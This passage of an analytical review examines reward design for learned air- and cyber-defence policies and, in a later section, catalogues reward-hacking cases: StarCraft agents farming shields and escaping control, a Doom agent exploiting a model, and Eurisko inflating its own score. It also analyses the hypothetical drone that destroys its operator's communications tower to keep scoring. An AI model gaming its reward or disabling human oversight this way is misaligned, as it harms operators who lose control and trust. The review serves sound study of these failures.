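These errors were more likely to matter because there were far more friendly aircraft in the sky than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles during the 30 days of the campaign. Two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 friendly flights, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units that Hawley counted.

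A missing reply was also weaker evidence of a missile than it might seem. If only 1% of friendly flights had failed to reply (an invented figure), silent friendly flights would have outnumbered missiles by about 410 to nine. The Defense Science Board found that the identification system "performed very poorly". The board also described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks, and recommended giving operators more control.

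Hawley reports that earlier operational tests had shown Patriot could misclassify objects, but that software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem and operator training did not cover it.

A learned policy could account for such errors only if its training included them. The simulator would need friendly aircraft, some with failed transponders, and the reward would need a penalty for shooting them down. If that penalty were four times the damage a missile would do, and a shot were equally likely to hit either, firing would be worthwhile only when the object was more than 80% likely to be a missile. Without the penalty, sparing a friendly aircraft would help a policy minimise damage only by saving the shot for another target.

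### Decoys

The misclassifications in 2003 did not require deception by Iraq, but an opponent can also cause errors deliberately with decoys, which are objects that resemble threats but do little or no harm. Palmas leaves decoys for future work, and Toubman and colleagues list them among the factors that reduce a missile's probability of kill. Decoys can therefore distort estimates of both the threat and the chance that a shot will stop it.

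If half the objects in Palmas's simulation were harmless decoys, and the sensor labelled them exactly as it labels high-payload drones, the average power of an object labelled high would fall from 2.05 to 0.49. The average for an object labelled low would fall only from 1.19 to 1.01. A policy trained without decoys would still favour objects labelled high, although they would be less than half as dangerous on average as those labelled low.

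Including decoys in training would help, but the designer would have to guess how many to include and how convincing to make them. An opponent who knew which features the defence relied on could change both, which is another case of Goodhart's law. Discounting every suspected decoy isn't safe either, since an opponent could make a real weapon look like one. Palmas's drones never respond to the defence, so his results provide no evidence about an opponent who adapts.

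Decoys can also work against a policy whose estimates are accurate. If the reward does not penalize the use of ammunition, the policy could correctly judge that most such objects are harmless and still use up its interceptors on them.

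## What changes when intermediate rewards are added?

Even with accurate threat estimates, a reward that counts only damage gives the learning algorithm little information about most decisions. In Palmas's simulation, the first drones arrive after about five seconds. By then the policy has made about 200 assignments, 50 for each of its four effectors, and received zero reward for all of them. When a drone hits a zone, the penalty doesn't show which assignment was the mistake. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it is worst when the reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives only at rare events that matter in themselves.

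Designers often add shaping rewards, which are frequent rewards for intermediate progress such as tracking a threat or firing at it. These can speed up learning, but they can also change which policy is best.

### Learning from damage alone

In *Optimizing Training Architectures for a High-Dimensional, Multi-Agent System in Missile Defence*, a thesis from the Royal Military College of Canada, Wilmott (2023) trained defenders with no shaping reward. The simulated attacker fires ten missiles at 15 targets, each worth between 0 and 1. Four defenders have eight interceptors each, and every interceptor hits. The reward is minus the value lost, and each missile that hits a target removes 70% of its remaining value. A target worth 1 therefore loses 0.7 to the first hit and 0.21 to the second. This rule is a compromise between counting every hit in full and counting only the first.

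Wilmott tested eight versions of the learned defence and three fixed rules on the same 100 scenarios. The table gives the average value lost.

| Defence | Attacker picks targets at random | Attacker fires one missile at a time at the most valuable target |
|---|---|---|
| Never fire at a missile that an interceptor is already heading for | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| Learned policies | 1.30 to 1.37 | 1.60 to 1.73 |
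| Fire at every opportunity | 1.41 | 2.17 |
| Fire at 5% of opportunities | 1.90 | 2.67 |

The learned policies lost to the first rule even against the random attacker they had trained against. Wilmott reports that they quickly learned to fire whenever they could and that their average reward did not noticeably improve during training. Wilmott attributes this to the large differences between scenarios, which made the reward vary widely whatever the defenders did.

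Credit assignment probably contributed. Since every interceptor hits, a second one fired at the same missile is always wasted, but this does no harm until the defender that fired it runs out of ammunition, perhaps dozens of steps later. A penalty at the moment of the wasted shot might have taught the defenders to wait. Wilmott did not try one, so the thesis doesn't show whether it would have helped.

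### Points for moving, attacking and exploring

In the NATO paper *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues used intermediate rewards to train a simulated enemy, the "red force". Its purpose was to show planners how an opponent might respond to their plans. In one scenario, the red force defends a stretch of coast against an attack that follows a fixed plan.

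| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| A unit moves | +0.5 |
| A unit attacks | +5 |
| The red force wins | +100, plus 1 for each of the 10,800 steps left |
| A unit strays too far from the area | −10 |

Chance and colleagues also tested a curiosity reward. A second neural network predicts the next state of the simulation, and the reward is the size of its error. Unfamiliar situations are harder to predict, so the policy gains reward by trying new things, and the reward shrinks as the network learns. This reward is unrelated to defending the coast, and they needed extra rules to contain it. These included the penalty for straying and a rule that set the reward to zero whenever a unit tried to enter impossible terrain, such as a ship moving onto land, so that the policy would not learn to explore the edges of the map.

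A policy trained on both the points and curiosity won about 85% of 500 test games. Chance and colleagues report that it did 18% better than a policy trained on points alone and 14% better than one trained on curiosity alone. The policy trained on curiosity therefore did slightly better than the one trained on points, even though only the points included a reward for winning. Chance and colleagues seem to have trained only one policy with each reward, so luck may explain part of these differences. They also didn't test a reward for winning alone, which would have shown whether the points for moving and attacking helped.

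Those points could in principle compete with winning. At a discount factor of 0.99, the default in the software they used, a win 300 steps away is worth about 520 points now. A unit that earned 5 points for attacking at every step forever would collect a discounted total of 500. The 85% win rate suggests that units did not pursue attack points instead of winning on a large scale, and ammunition limits may have prevented it. But the designers had not intended 300 steps of attacking to be worth nearly as much as holding the coast.

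### A bonus that changes the best plan

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a well-known case in which a program pursued a bonus instead of its intended goal. Randløv and Alstrøm were training the program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the starting point. Rewards for keeping units healthy can cause similar problems, as in a StarCraft case described in the next section.

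A bonus can do harm even without a loop. Suppose a defence has two interceptors, each with a 70% chance of success. In the first step, a light drone that would do 2 units of damage comes within range. In the second, a heavy drone that would do 10 units arrives. The defence can fire one interceptor at each drone, or let the light one through and fire both at the heavy one.

| | One interceptor at each drone | Both at the heavy drone |
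|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Drones engaged | 2 | 1 |
| Return from damage alone | −3.6 | −2.9 |
| Return with a bonus of 1 per drone engaged | −1.6 | −1.9 |

Saving both interceptors for the heavy drone is the better plan, but the bonus makes the other plan score higher, as would any bonus above 0.7. A smaller bonus would not change the ranking here, but it could in an engagement where the two plans' scores are closer.

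### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of bonus never changes the best policy. The designer chooses a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to every state. When the simulation moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Each step adds the potential of the new state and subtracts that of the old one, so the intermediate terms cancel over an episode. As the derivation in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, an episode of T steps gains a total of

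γᵀ · Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The policy has no influence over the first state. If the potential is zero whenever an episode ends, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly requires, the added rewards shift the return of every policy starting from the same state by the same amount, so the policies' ranking does not change. Individual steps in a loop may still earn positive rewards, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that no policy can raise its total by repeating the loop.

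In the two-drone example, without discounting, the potential could be the number of drones engaged so far. Firing at the light drone in the first step would then earn +1. When the episode ends, the potential drops to zero and the policy loses that 1, so the returns are still −3.6 and −2.9. If the designer forgot to set the final potential to zero, the two plans would gain 2 and 1 in total, as with the plain bonus.

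A better potential would be the negative of the expected remaining damage. That is −2.9 at the start, −3 when one interceptor is left for the heavy drone, and −0.9 when two are left. Firing at the light drone now gives an average reward of −0.7 in the first step, while holding fire gives 0. The average reward in the second step is 0 either way. The whole loss from using the interceptor too early therefore appears at the moment of the decision, information that Wilmott's defenders lacked.

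The ideal potential equals the best return achievable from each state. Klassen notes that such a potential would make learning easy, but a designer who knew it would hardly need to train a policy. In practice, the potential has to be an estimate, such as the expected loss under a simple firing rule. A poor estimate may slow learning, but it does not change which policy is best. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains this by showing that, for several common algorithms, adding the shaping reward has the same effect on learning as using the potential as the initial estimate of each state's value.

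A direct tracking bonus rewards every step in which an effector stays on its target, while a potential-based one rewards only improvement in tracking. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* illustrates this contrast. The difference could matter in a simulation like Palmas's, where time locked on to targets was only weakly related to damage. A policy trained on the direct bonus could gain reward by staying locked on to a drone it had little chance of stopping.

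Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any bonus of another form that depends only on the two states and the action can change the best policy in some problem, unless it just rescales the original reward. It may not do so in a particular defence simulation.

Later work has extended the guarantee. It also holds when potentials change over time, and *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proved a similar result for several learners with different goals, which would cover a defender training against an attacker that also learns. In 2015, researchers published a method for turning any bonus into a potential-based one. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a 2022 paper showed that this conversion can still change the best policy. The 2022 paper proposed shrinking the bonus to zero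 during training.

Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistakes in the original reward. If the asset values are wrong, the policy that scores best under them still scores best after shaping.

### Five rewards for cyber defence

The most thorough recent comparison of sparse and frequent rewards comes from a related problem, where a policy decides which computers in a network to protect or repair. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained policies with five rewards and scored all of them by the number of computers the attacker controlled.

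The first simulator Bates and colleagues used, Yawning Titan, models an attacker spreading along a chain of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 computers, called nodes. The attacker attacks in 90% of steps and always succeeds. At each step the defender can scan the network, restore one node or place a decoy, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The researchers ran the training 25 times for each setting and tested every policy over 1,000 episodes.

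Each step was scored at its worst moment, because the usual reward would not count the loss of a node that an attacker captured and the defender restored before the step ended. The experiments also varied who acts first. The table gives averages over all five network sizes and three orders of play.

| Reward | Given at each step | Compromised nodes | Compromised nodes, worst 5% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
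| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | 2.69 | 2.87 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | 10.29 | 10.90 |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | 6.29 | 6.60 |
| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised node, plus penalties for actions | 6.21 | 6.52 |

The gap grew with the size of the network. With 50 nodes and the attacker acting first, the best possible average is 0.90. Both sparse rewards that included +1 for a clean network reached it in all 25 training runs. The two dense rewards never reached it and averaged 12.53 and 10.05.

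In that test, restoring each captured node immediately earns the highest possible return under both the dense negative and sparse positive rewards, because it leaves no node compromised at the end of the step. The dense negative reward therefore described the goal no worse than the sparse positive one. Training found this policy only with the sparse positive reward, so a correct objective was not enough to produce a good policy.

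Bates and colleagues did not fully isolate the reason. The size of the rewards may be part of it, since the dense reward can fall to −50 in one step while the sparse rewards stay between −1 and 1. In a separate test, adding the same constant to every reward could disrupt learning under their main algorithm's standard settings, although it left the best policy unchanged. Training was focused on reducing large errors in predicting returns, at the expense of improving the policy. But the sparse rewards that included +1 for a clean network also did better on average with a second algorithm, DQN.

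There are exceptions. When the order of play was mixed in the 50-node network, every reward did badly, averaging 18 to 33 compromised nodes. When DQN was used and the defender acted first, the dense negative reward did best, averaging 0.77 compromised nodes compared with 1.25 and 2.12 for the two successful sparse rewards. One published figure must be wrong, because it gives an average of 8.73 compromised nodes in a network of five. The overall average of 6.21 for that reward implies that the correct figure is about 1.65.

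### Protecting the most important server

The second simulator, MiniCAGE, is closer to a defence with assets of unequal value. It has 13 computers in three groups, and the attacker must work through user and business machines to reach an operational server. The standard reward gives −10 when the attacker disrupts that server, smaller penalties for compromised machines, and −1 each time the defender restores a machine. The sparse negative reward gives −1 when the attacker disrupts the server and 0 otherwise. The sparse positive reward gives +1 while no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user group.

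| Reward | Compromised machines | Compromised machines, worst 5% of results | Disruptions of the server per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Standard, dense | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |

The reward that penalised only the disruption of the server produced the most disruptions. The standard reward, which also penalised the steps leading up to a disruption, nearly eliminated them. This is evidence that intermediate rewards help, although the standard reward's larger penalty for the disruption itself may also have contributed.

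Bates and colleagues nevertheless prefer the sparse positive reward because its policies kept the attacker mostly among the user machines. Full control of a business machine occurred 1.31 times per episode, compared with 21.80 under the standard reward. They suggest that better tuning might reduce the server disruptions. Their preference depends on a value judgement, however, because their score counts a user's computer and the operational server equally. For someone who cares mainly about the server, 0.03 disruptions per episode is much better than 0.28.

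The sparse positive policies also restored machines less often, about 66 times per episode compared with 86, although nothing in their reward discouraged it. Stopping the attacker early presumably left less to repair. This weakens the case for penalising every action that should be used sparingly, but restoring a machine, unlike firing an interceptor, does not deplete a stock.

### When a damage signal fades

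Bates and colleagues warn against sparse rewards that depend only on a bad outcome. As the policy improves, the outcome becomes rarer, so the reward provides less information for further improvement.

The original sparse negative reward failed because it gives the same 0 whether one node or nine out of ten are compromised, so a policy that has learned to avoid total loss gains little reward by improving further. The negative sign was not the cause. In a ten-node network, subtracting 1 from the sparse positive reward made it 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise, and the policies did about as well as before.

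A reward that counts every hit on a defended asset has no such flat stretch, since one hit always scores worse than none. But its signal can still become very infrequent. Suppose one policy lets a hit through in 40% of attacks and another in 20%. Separating them by two standard errors, a common statistical threshold, would take about 40 simulated attacks with each policy. If the rates were 2% and 1%, it would take about 1,200.

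Palmas's policy is far from that point, because it still allowed 41% of the possible damage. The signal is more likely to fade in an easier scenario, or for a highly valued asset that the policy already protects well.

Using the sparse positive reward from cyber defence in air defence would cause two problems. Cyber episodes always last 100 steps, but the length of Palmas's episodes depends on the defence, so a reward of +1 for every step without a hit would encourage the policy to prolong the attack. The policy would also receive this reward during the first five seconds, when no drone can reach a zone regardless of what the policy does.

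The cyber-defence problem is also easier in other ways. A captured computer can return to normal but a destroyed radar cannot, so each cyber-defence episode gives the policy many chances to learn the difference between a clean network and a compromised one. The effects of a bad choice may appear within a step or two, and repairs use no ammunition. When the attacker acted first, the best policy in Yawning Titan restored a node at every step. Bates and colleagues attribute part of their success to each episode beginning in or near the desired state, and they do not claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere.

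### When training needs extra rewards

Some objectives are practically impossible to learn without intermediate rewards. Suppose a policy receives a reward of 1 for stopping all fifty drones in an attack and 0 otherwise. If an untrained policy has an independent 50% chance of stopping each drone, it would succeed less than once in a quadrillion attacks. Even Palmas's 80 million training steps would almost certainly include no successes to learn from.

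Oh and colleagues address this problem by adding a point for each interception, but this is guaranteed to be harmless only if the reward for complete success is arbitrarily large. A potential equal to the number of threats intercepted so far, returning to zero at the end, would give a similar early signal without that condition.

Rewards based on damage, by contrast, provide feedback from the start of training, because a poor policy suffers plenty of hits. Palmas used no shaping reward, and his policy still improved on the hand-written rule. Wilmott's defenders also suffered hits, but did not learn to save ammunition. This suggests that extra rewards are most useful when an action's consequences come late, as when an interceptor is wasted early in an attack.

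The usual argument for accepting a plain bonus is that a policy with a slightly distorted goal may still outperform one that has learned almost nothing. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) notes that extra rewards can speed up learning when the original ones are sparse, but that arbitrary ones can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping avoids this distortion, but someone has to find a useful potential. Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether this is possible when the defender sees only part of the network. In a simulator, the program can calculate the potential from the true state, so the shaping rewards cancel regardless of what the policy sees, but finding a potential that gives helpful guidance is harder.

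None of the air-defence studies described so far compares a damage-only reward with a plain bonus and a potential-based version of the same bonus. Wilmott's simulation would suit this comparison because a simple rule outperforms the learned defenders there by not firing twice at the same missile. If the learned defenders matched the rule once potential-based shaping was added, that would suggest that the delay in reward was the main obstacle.

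## Which cases of unintended behaviour are documented?

Most well-documented cases of reward hacking come from games. A few brief reports describe cases in military simulations. The best-known military story is about an experiment that never took place.

A policy can behave badly without hacking its reward. Wilmott's missile-defence policies, for example, wasted interceptors because they had learned badly rather than found a loophole in the reward. The table lists the main cases and claims, roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

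| Case or claim | Evidence | Resemblance to defence allocation |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in Doom stops monsters from firing | The researchers' own paper | One player avoids projectiles |
| Eurisko designs odd fleets, and one of its rules inflates its own score | The designer's own account | Choice of ships within a fixed budget |
| StarCraft agents let enemy shields recover | A researcher's recollection, published in 2026 | Several units divide their fire among enemies |
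| StarCraft agents leave the area where they have control | Another researcher's recollection, published in 2026 | Several units divide their fire among enemies |
| Units in the Atlatl wargame take risks on the last turn | A remark in a paper, without counts | Ground units fight over a city |
| Rewards have unexpected effects in simulated air missions | A general warning | Aircraft attack air defences |
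| A drone attacks its operator | None, since no experiment took place | A drone attacks air defences |

### Enemy shields in StarCraft II

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of small battles in the computer game StarCraft II that test how well separately controlled units learn to cooperate. Each unit on one side has its own learning agent, which sees only what is near that unit. The game's built-in program controls the other side with hand-written rules. The learning agents' aim is to win as many battles as possible.

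A win comes only at the end of a battle, so the default reward also gives points for damaging and killing enemy units. Protoss enemies have shields that an attacker has to wear down before it can damage their health. A shield grows back if it isn't hit for a while.

Mikayel Samvelyan describes a case from StarCraft in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning. The reward counted damage to shields as well as to health. When the agents could have killed a Protoss unit, they repeatedly let its shield recover and then shot the shield down again.

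Whether this increases the agents' discounted reward depends on the other rewards and the discount factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that killing an enemy that has lost its shield would earn 110 points now. The agents could instead wait 20 steps for the shield to regain 50 points, then destroy the shield and kill the unit for a total of 160. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Samvelyan and colleagues used in their published experiments, the delayed 160 is worth about 131, so waiting is better.

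If the kill also wins the battle and earns a bonus of 200, killing the unit at once is worth 310 and waiting is worth about 294. The bonus removes the incentive to wait, but only because the discount lowers the value of later rewards enough. With Palmas's discount factor of 0.998, waiting would be worth about 346, and the agents would again do better by letting the shield recover.

Dharna and colleagues write that the researchers patched the exploit, but do not explain how. The researchers could have subtracted a point for every point a shield regained, so that letting it recover and shooting it down again would gain nothing.

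Dharna and colleagues also describe a boat-racing agent that found a similar loop in 2016. Its reward was the game's score, which included points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

Palmas's damage sum doesn't have this problem, because it gives no positive reward that a policy could collect repeatedly. The problem could appear in a defence simulator that rewarded driving drones away. If a jammed drone turned back and could return later, a policy might get more reward for repelling it five times than for shooting it down once.

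### Leaving the fight to the built-in program

The StarCraft agents also found an exploit when they had no intermediate ("shaping") rewards. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's creators, recalls that in the first of these experiments, the reward rose during training and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the battles, they found that the units had learned to run out of the area where the agents could control them, and the game's built-in program took over and fought in their place.

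If these runs used the benchmark's sparse reward (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), the reward matched the stated goal. The fault was in the connection between the game and the training software. Samvelyan and colleagues changed what happened at the boundary so that the built-in program no longer intervened. It is unclear which exploit they found first, because Dharna and colleagues place this one after the shield exploit, while Foerster places it in the earliest experiments of its kind.

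The benchmark paper describes a related precaution. A StarCraft unit without orders normally fires back when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues turned this off for the learning side because they wanted the agents to discover tactics themselves.

The side with the learning agents won more battles, so the win rate would not have revealed the problem. The researchers had to watch the agents to find out that the agents were no longer doing the fighting.

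A defence simulator could have a similar weakness. Suppose it replaces any impossible assignment, such as firing at a drone that is already down, with the choice of a good hand-written rule. If the rule still chooses better than the policy does, the policy can raise its return by making impossible assignments. Palmas's simulator avoids this by preventing the policy from selecting inactive drones.

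A designer may want a policy to refer difficult decisions to a human operator. But if training treats the operator as always available and nearly always right, it rewards the policy for referring too many decisions. In a real attack, the operator might then receive fifty decisions with only a few seconds to make them.

### Flaws in the simulated world

An agent can also exploit errors in how a simulator represents the threat. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to avoid fireballs thrown by monsters in the computer game Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber first trained neural networks to predict what the game would do next, then trained the agent inside that predicted world, which can take much less computation than running the original game.

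In some runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent had found situations that were rare or absent in the prediction network's training data, where the network's predictions were wrong.

This case resembles missile defence more than most game examples do, because the agent appeared to stop projectiles by exploiting an error in the model of the attacker. Exploiting the error was unusually easy in this experiment because the agent could see the prediction network's internal memory. A policy that receives only radar tracks would have less information for finding such errors. But a designer who replaced a slow simulation of missile flight with a learned approximation would face the same risk, and couldn't detect the problem from the training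 reward alone.

Fixing one flaw may leave others for the agents to find. In a hide-and-seek simulation published by Bowen Baker and colleagues in 2020, the playing area at first had no edge. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for going too far outside it. The seekers later learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to force ramps through the outer wall so that the seekers couldn't use them.

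Chance and colleagues took similar precautions in the NATO wargaming study described earlier, but a precaution doesn't establish that the behaviour ever occurred.

### The last turn in Atlatl

Black and Darken (2024) briefly mention a military example in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in Atlatl, a deliberately simple wargame from the US Naval Postgraduate School in which ground units move around a board of hexagons, fight units on neighbouring hexagons and compete for a city. The reward includes 25 points at the end of the game, which they say discourages units from moving into enemy range on the last turn. They do not say how often units did this or give an example.

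The rest of the reward suggests why it might have happened. At each step the agent receives

max(change in game score, 0) · (current friendly strength / original friendly strength)

plus the 25 points if the game has ended. The game score rises when the agent's side damages the enemy or holds the city, and falls when the side suffers damage. Because the formula replaces every fall in the score with zero, the agent never pays for its losses directly. It pays only through the second factor, which makes later rewards smaller as its force weakens.

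Losing a tenth of the force's original strength halfway through the game reduces the value of later gains, but the same loss at the end of the last turn carries no penalty because no gains follow it.

Suppose a unit at full strength uses the last turn to take a city, which adds 24 points, and an enemy then does 40 points of damage to the unit. The game score falls by 16. If the simulator counts the two events in separate steps, the agent receives a reward of up to 24 for a move that lowered the score. If it counts them together, the agent receives 0, the same as for a move that changes nothing. Either way, the reward gives the agent no reason to stay out of the enemy's range.

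The benefit of the 25 points is harder to explain. As printed, the formula adds them at the end of every game, whatever the units have done. If every game lasts equally long, this raises every return by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. The printed formula may omit a condition, such as the unit's survival, or the bonus may have affected how the algorithm learned, as a constant added to every reward did in the cyber-defence experiments.

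Black and Darken used a discount factor of 0.93, which makes 25 points now worth more than four times as much as 25 points twenty steps later. If a game can end early because one side has lost all its units, the bonus could therefore give an agent a reason to end the game sooner, even by losing. Nothing in the paper indicates that any agent did this.

Black and Darken evaluated the agents by the game score, which counts friendly losses. On a five-by-five board, their better type of agent averaged 225 points, compared with 124 for a rule-based player. On a twelve-by-twelve board, it averaged −909, while the rule-based player averaged 129. They attribute the decline to the greater complexity of large boards and limited training. A reward that doesn't directly penalise friendly losses may also have contributed, but they don't report testing one that does.

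### Simulated air missions

Zhang, Xu and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, studied learned policies that controlled aircraft attacking surface-to-air missile sites (*Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, 2020). They used highly simplified missions in a standard US Department of Defense combat simulation. The strike aircraft learned to cooperate with aircraft that jammed the defence's radar or acted as decoys.

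Researchers using a serious military simulator warn in their recommendations that reward functions can change behaviour "in often unexpected ways" and that designers must take care to capture "risk and intent". The warning is evidence that they considered the problem important, but the published summary does not describe the behaviour that prompted it. A designer therefore can't learn from the summary which reward caused which mistake, or whether changing the reward corrected it.

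Zhang and colleagues also report that pure reinforcement learning was prone to "learning collapse", in which training destroys a policy's earlier progress. A collapsed policy may behave very strangely even if its reward is sound. They recommend an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. This addresses a fault in the learning method but would not fix a badly written reward.

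The air-defence simulations described in earlier sections do not contain a clear case of reward hacking either. Summers's policies ran short of interceptors because of a poor approximation. Palmas's policy may abandon the least valuable zones, but this arguably follows from his asset values. Neither study reports that the designer had to stop a policy from raising its reward through a loophole.

### Eurisko and the Traveller tournaments

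One of the oldest cases involves Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. It searched for useful rules of thumb and could modify its own rules. Lenat used it to design a fleet for a 1981 tournament of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a space combat game in which each player spends a fixed budget on warships. Eurisko tested its designs in simulated battles and used the results to improve them.

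The fleet Eurisko produced consisted mostly of large numbers of slow, heavily armed ships. Experienced players did not expect it to do well, but it won. The organisers changed the rules for the following year, and Lenat and Eurisko won again with a different fleet. According to a frequently repeated account of the second tournament, Eurisko's tactics included destroying its own damaged ships because they made the fleet less manoeuvrable.

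Eurisko's fleets won under the tournament's rules, which is what the tournament rewarded. Their strange designs would count as a failure only if someone had wanted them to work in a real war, where the same gaps in the rules might not exist. The program also had help from Lenat, who regularly reviewed its results and discarded unpromising ones. He later gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%.

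The tactic of destroying damaged ships has a close equivalent in defence rewards. Suppose a designer rewards the average health of the surviving assets, and three assets have health of 1, 1 and 0.25, an average of 0.75. Losing the damaged asset raises the average to 1, so the policy gains reward by letting it be destroyed. Summers's cost formula doesn't have this fault, because it penalises all the health that each asset loses, including the last 0.25.

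Eurisko also produced a clear case of reward hacking outside the tournament. The program scored the worth of each of its rules partly by the discoveries the rule had helped to make. Lenat reported in 1983 that one new rule quickly reached almost the highest possible score. He found that it looked for valuable discoveries by other rules and added its own name to the list of discoverers.

The program could rewrite its own code, including any ordinary safeguard. Lenat eventually protected a small part of the code from modification. A policy like Palmas's has much less opportunity to interfere with its score, because it can only choose which drone each effector aims at.

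### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone. The drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator sometimes ordered it not to attack. As Hamilton told it, the drone killed the operator, who was preventing it from earning points. After training penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give orders.

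News reports around the world presented this as the result of a test. Hamilton then told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, that he had misspoken. He said the story was a thought experiment and the Air Force had never run such a simulation, though he considered the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that there had been one. The story is therefore not evidence of how any trained system has behaved.

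The incentive it describes can still be checked with invented numbers. Suppose a drone has ten weapons and earns one point for each of ten missile sites it destroys. If the operator forbids four of the strikes and the drone obeys, it earns 6 points. If it first uses one weapon to destroy the communications tower, it can use the other nine on missile sites and earn 9. Penalising the drone for killing the operator does not change either score, so destroying the tower still earns more.

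A policy could learn the plan only if the simulator included a tower that the drone could attack, and if destroying the tower stopped the operator's orders. The drone would also have to be allowed to strike whenever it received no order. If each strike needed approval, a drone that destroyed the tower first would score 0 points. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the drone may do when it loses contact, which most retellings of the story leave out.

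### Cases from fielded systems

None of the work discussed so far documents reward hacking by a learned allocation policy in a fielded defence system. The closest real failures are the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but Patriot classified those aircraft with programmed rules, not a learned policy. A public case may still exist, because most of these sources are research papers, and a fielded failure would more likely appear in an accident inquiry, an audit or a naval safety record.

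The simplest explanation for the gap is that armed forces have fielded few such policies, or none. Autenrieb and Ostermann describe the use of learned methods in safety-critical missions as limited. In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, another RAND report, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) advise the US Department of Defense to consider starting with narrow AI on smaller problems before trying broader systems. This advice fits an early stage of adoption, but it is not a record of what the department has already deployed.

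Even a fielded policy might have few opportunities to fail. Zhang and colleagues point out that very few real missions have been flown against air defences compared with the amounts of data that machine learning normally uses, and that virtually all of them succeeded. A defence system might wait on alert for years and then face one serious attack, so an exploit that appears in one attack out of a hundred could go unseen for the system's whole service life.

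Secrecy is also a plausible explanation, but it is difficult to test. Governments have a reason not to reveal how an opponent could make a defence misallocate its interceptors. The Patriot shootdowns still became public, partly because they killed allied and American aircrew and led to formal investigations. A poor allocation would be harder to detect. If a missile got through and hit a depot, investigators might reasonably conclude that the defence had too few interceptors, especially if nobody had calculated what a better allocation would have saved.

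The most convincing explanation for why so few cases from simulations are documented is that researchers fix exploits without writing about them. The passages on the reward and the shields in the StarCraft benchmark paper do not mention that agents had exploited them. Samvelyan's account of this appeared seven years later, in a collection whose editors had asked researchers for such stories, and 16 of its 26 accounts had not been formally documented before. Black and Darken mentioned the last turn only because they had to explain a term in their reward.

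Military researchers do publish disappointing results. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a dissertation from the Naval Postgraduate School, reports that first tests of a layered system of learned commanders and subordinates showed no improvement in performance. Black had to include those results because the system was a main subject of the dissertation. Researchers can more easily leave out an exploit that they notice and fix within a day.

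The collection by Dharna and colleagues cannot be used to estimate how common such exploits are, because its editors chose memorable cases and nobody knows how many training runs produced nothing worth reporting. The lack of cases from air-defence research does not show that exploits are rare there either. As an example with invented numbers, if ten independent studies each had a 50% chance of running into an exploit and, if they did, a 10% chance of reporting it, there would be a 60% chance that none of the ten reported one.

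## How can the objective be specified better?

A weighted damage sum requires the designer to express every preference as a number, and training then lowers the average of that sum as far as it can. Each method below changes part of this approach.

| Method | What it changes | Closest test in the studies discussed here |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Adds limits that the policy has to meet | Sharing out a radar's time |
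| Ordered objectives | Ranks goals instead of weighting them | None |
| Tail-risk measures | Judges a policy by its bad cases | None |
| Inverse reward design | Treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants | A robot on a grid |
| Staying near a trusted policy | Limits how far training can move the policy | Traffic, epidemics and insulin |
| Goals set by the commander | Makes the goal an input to the policy | Choosing ammunition against ground targets |
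| Language-model assignment | States part of the goal in words | One simulated air defence |

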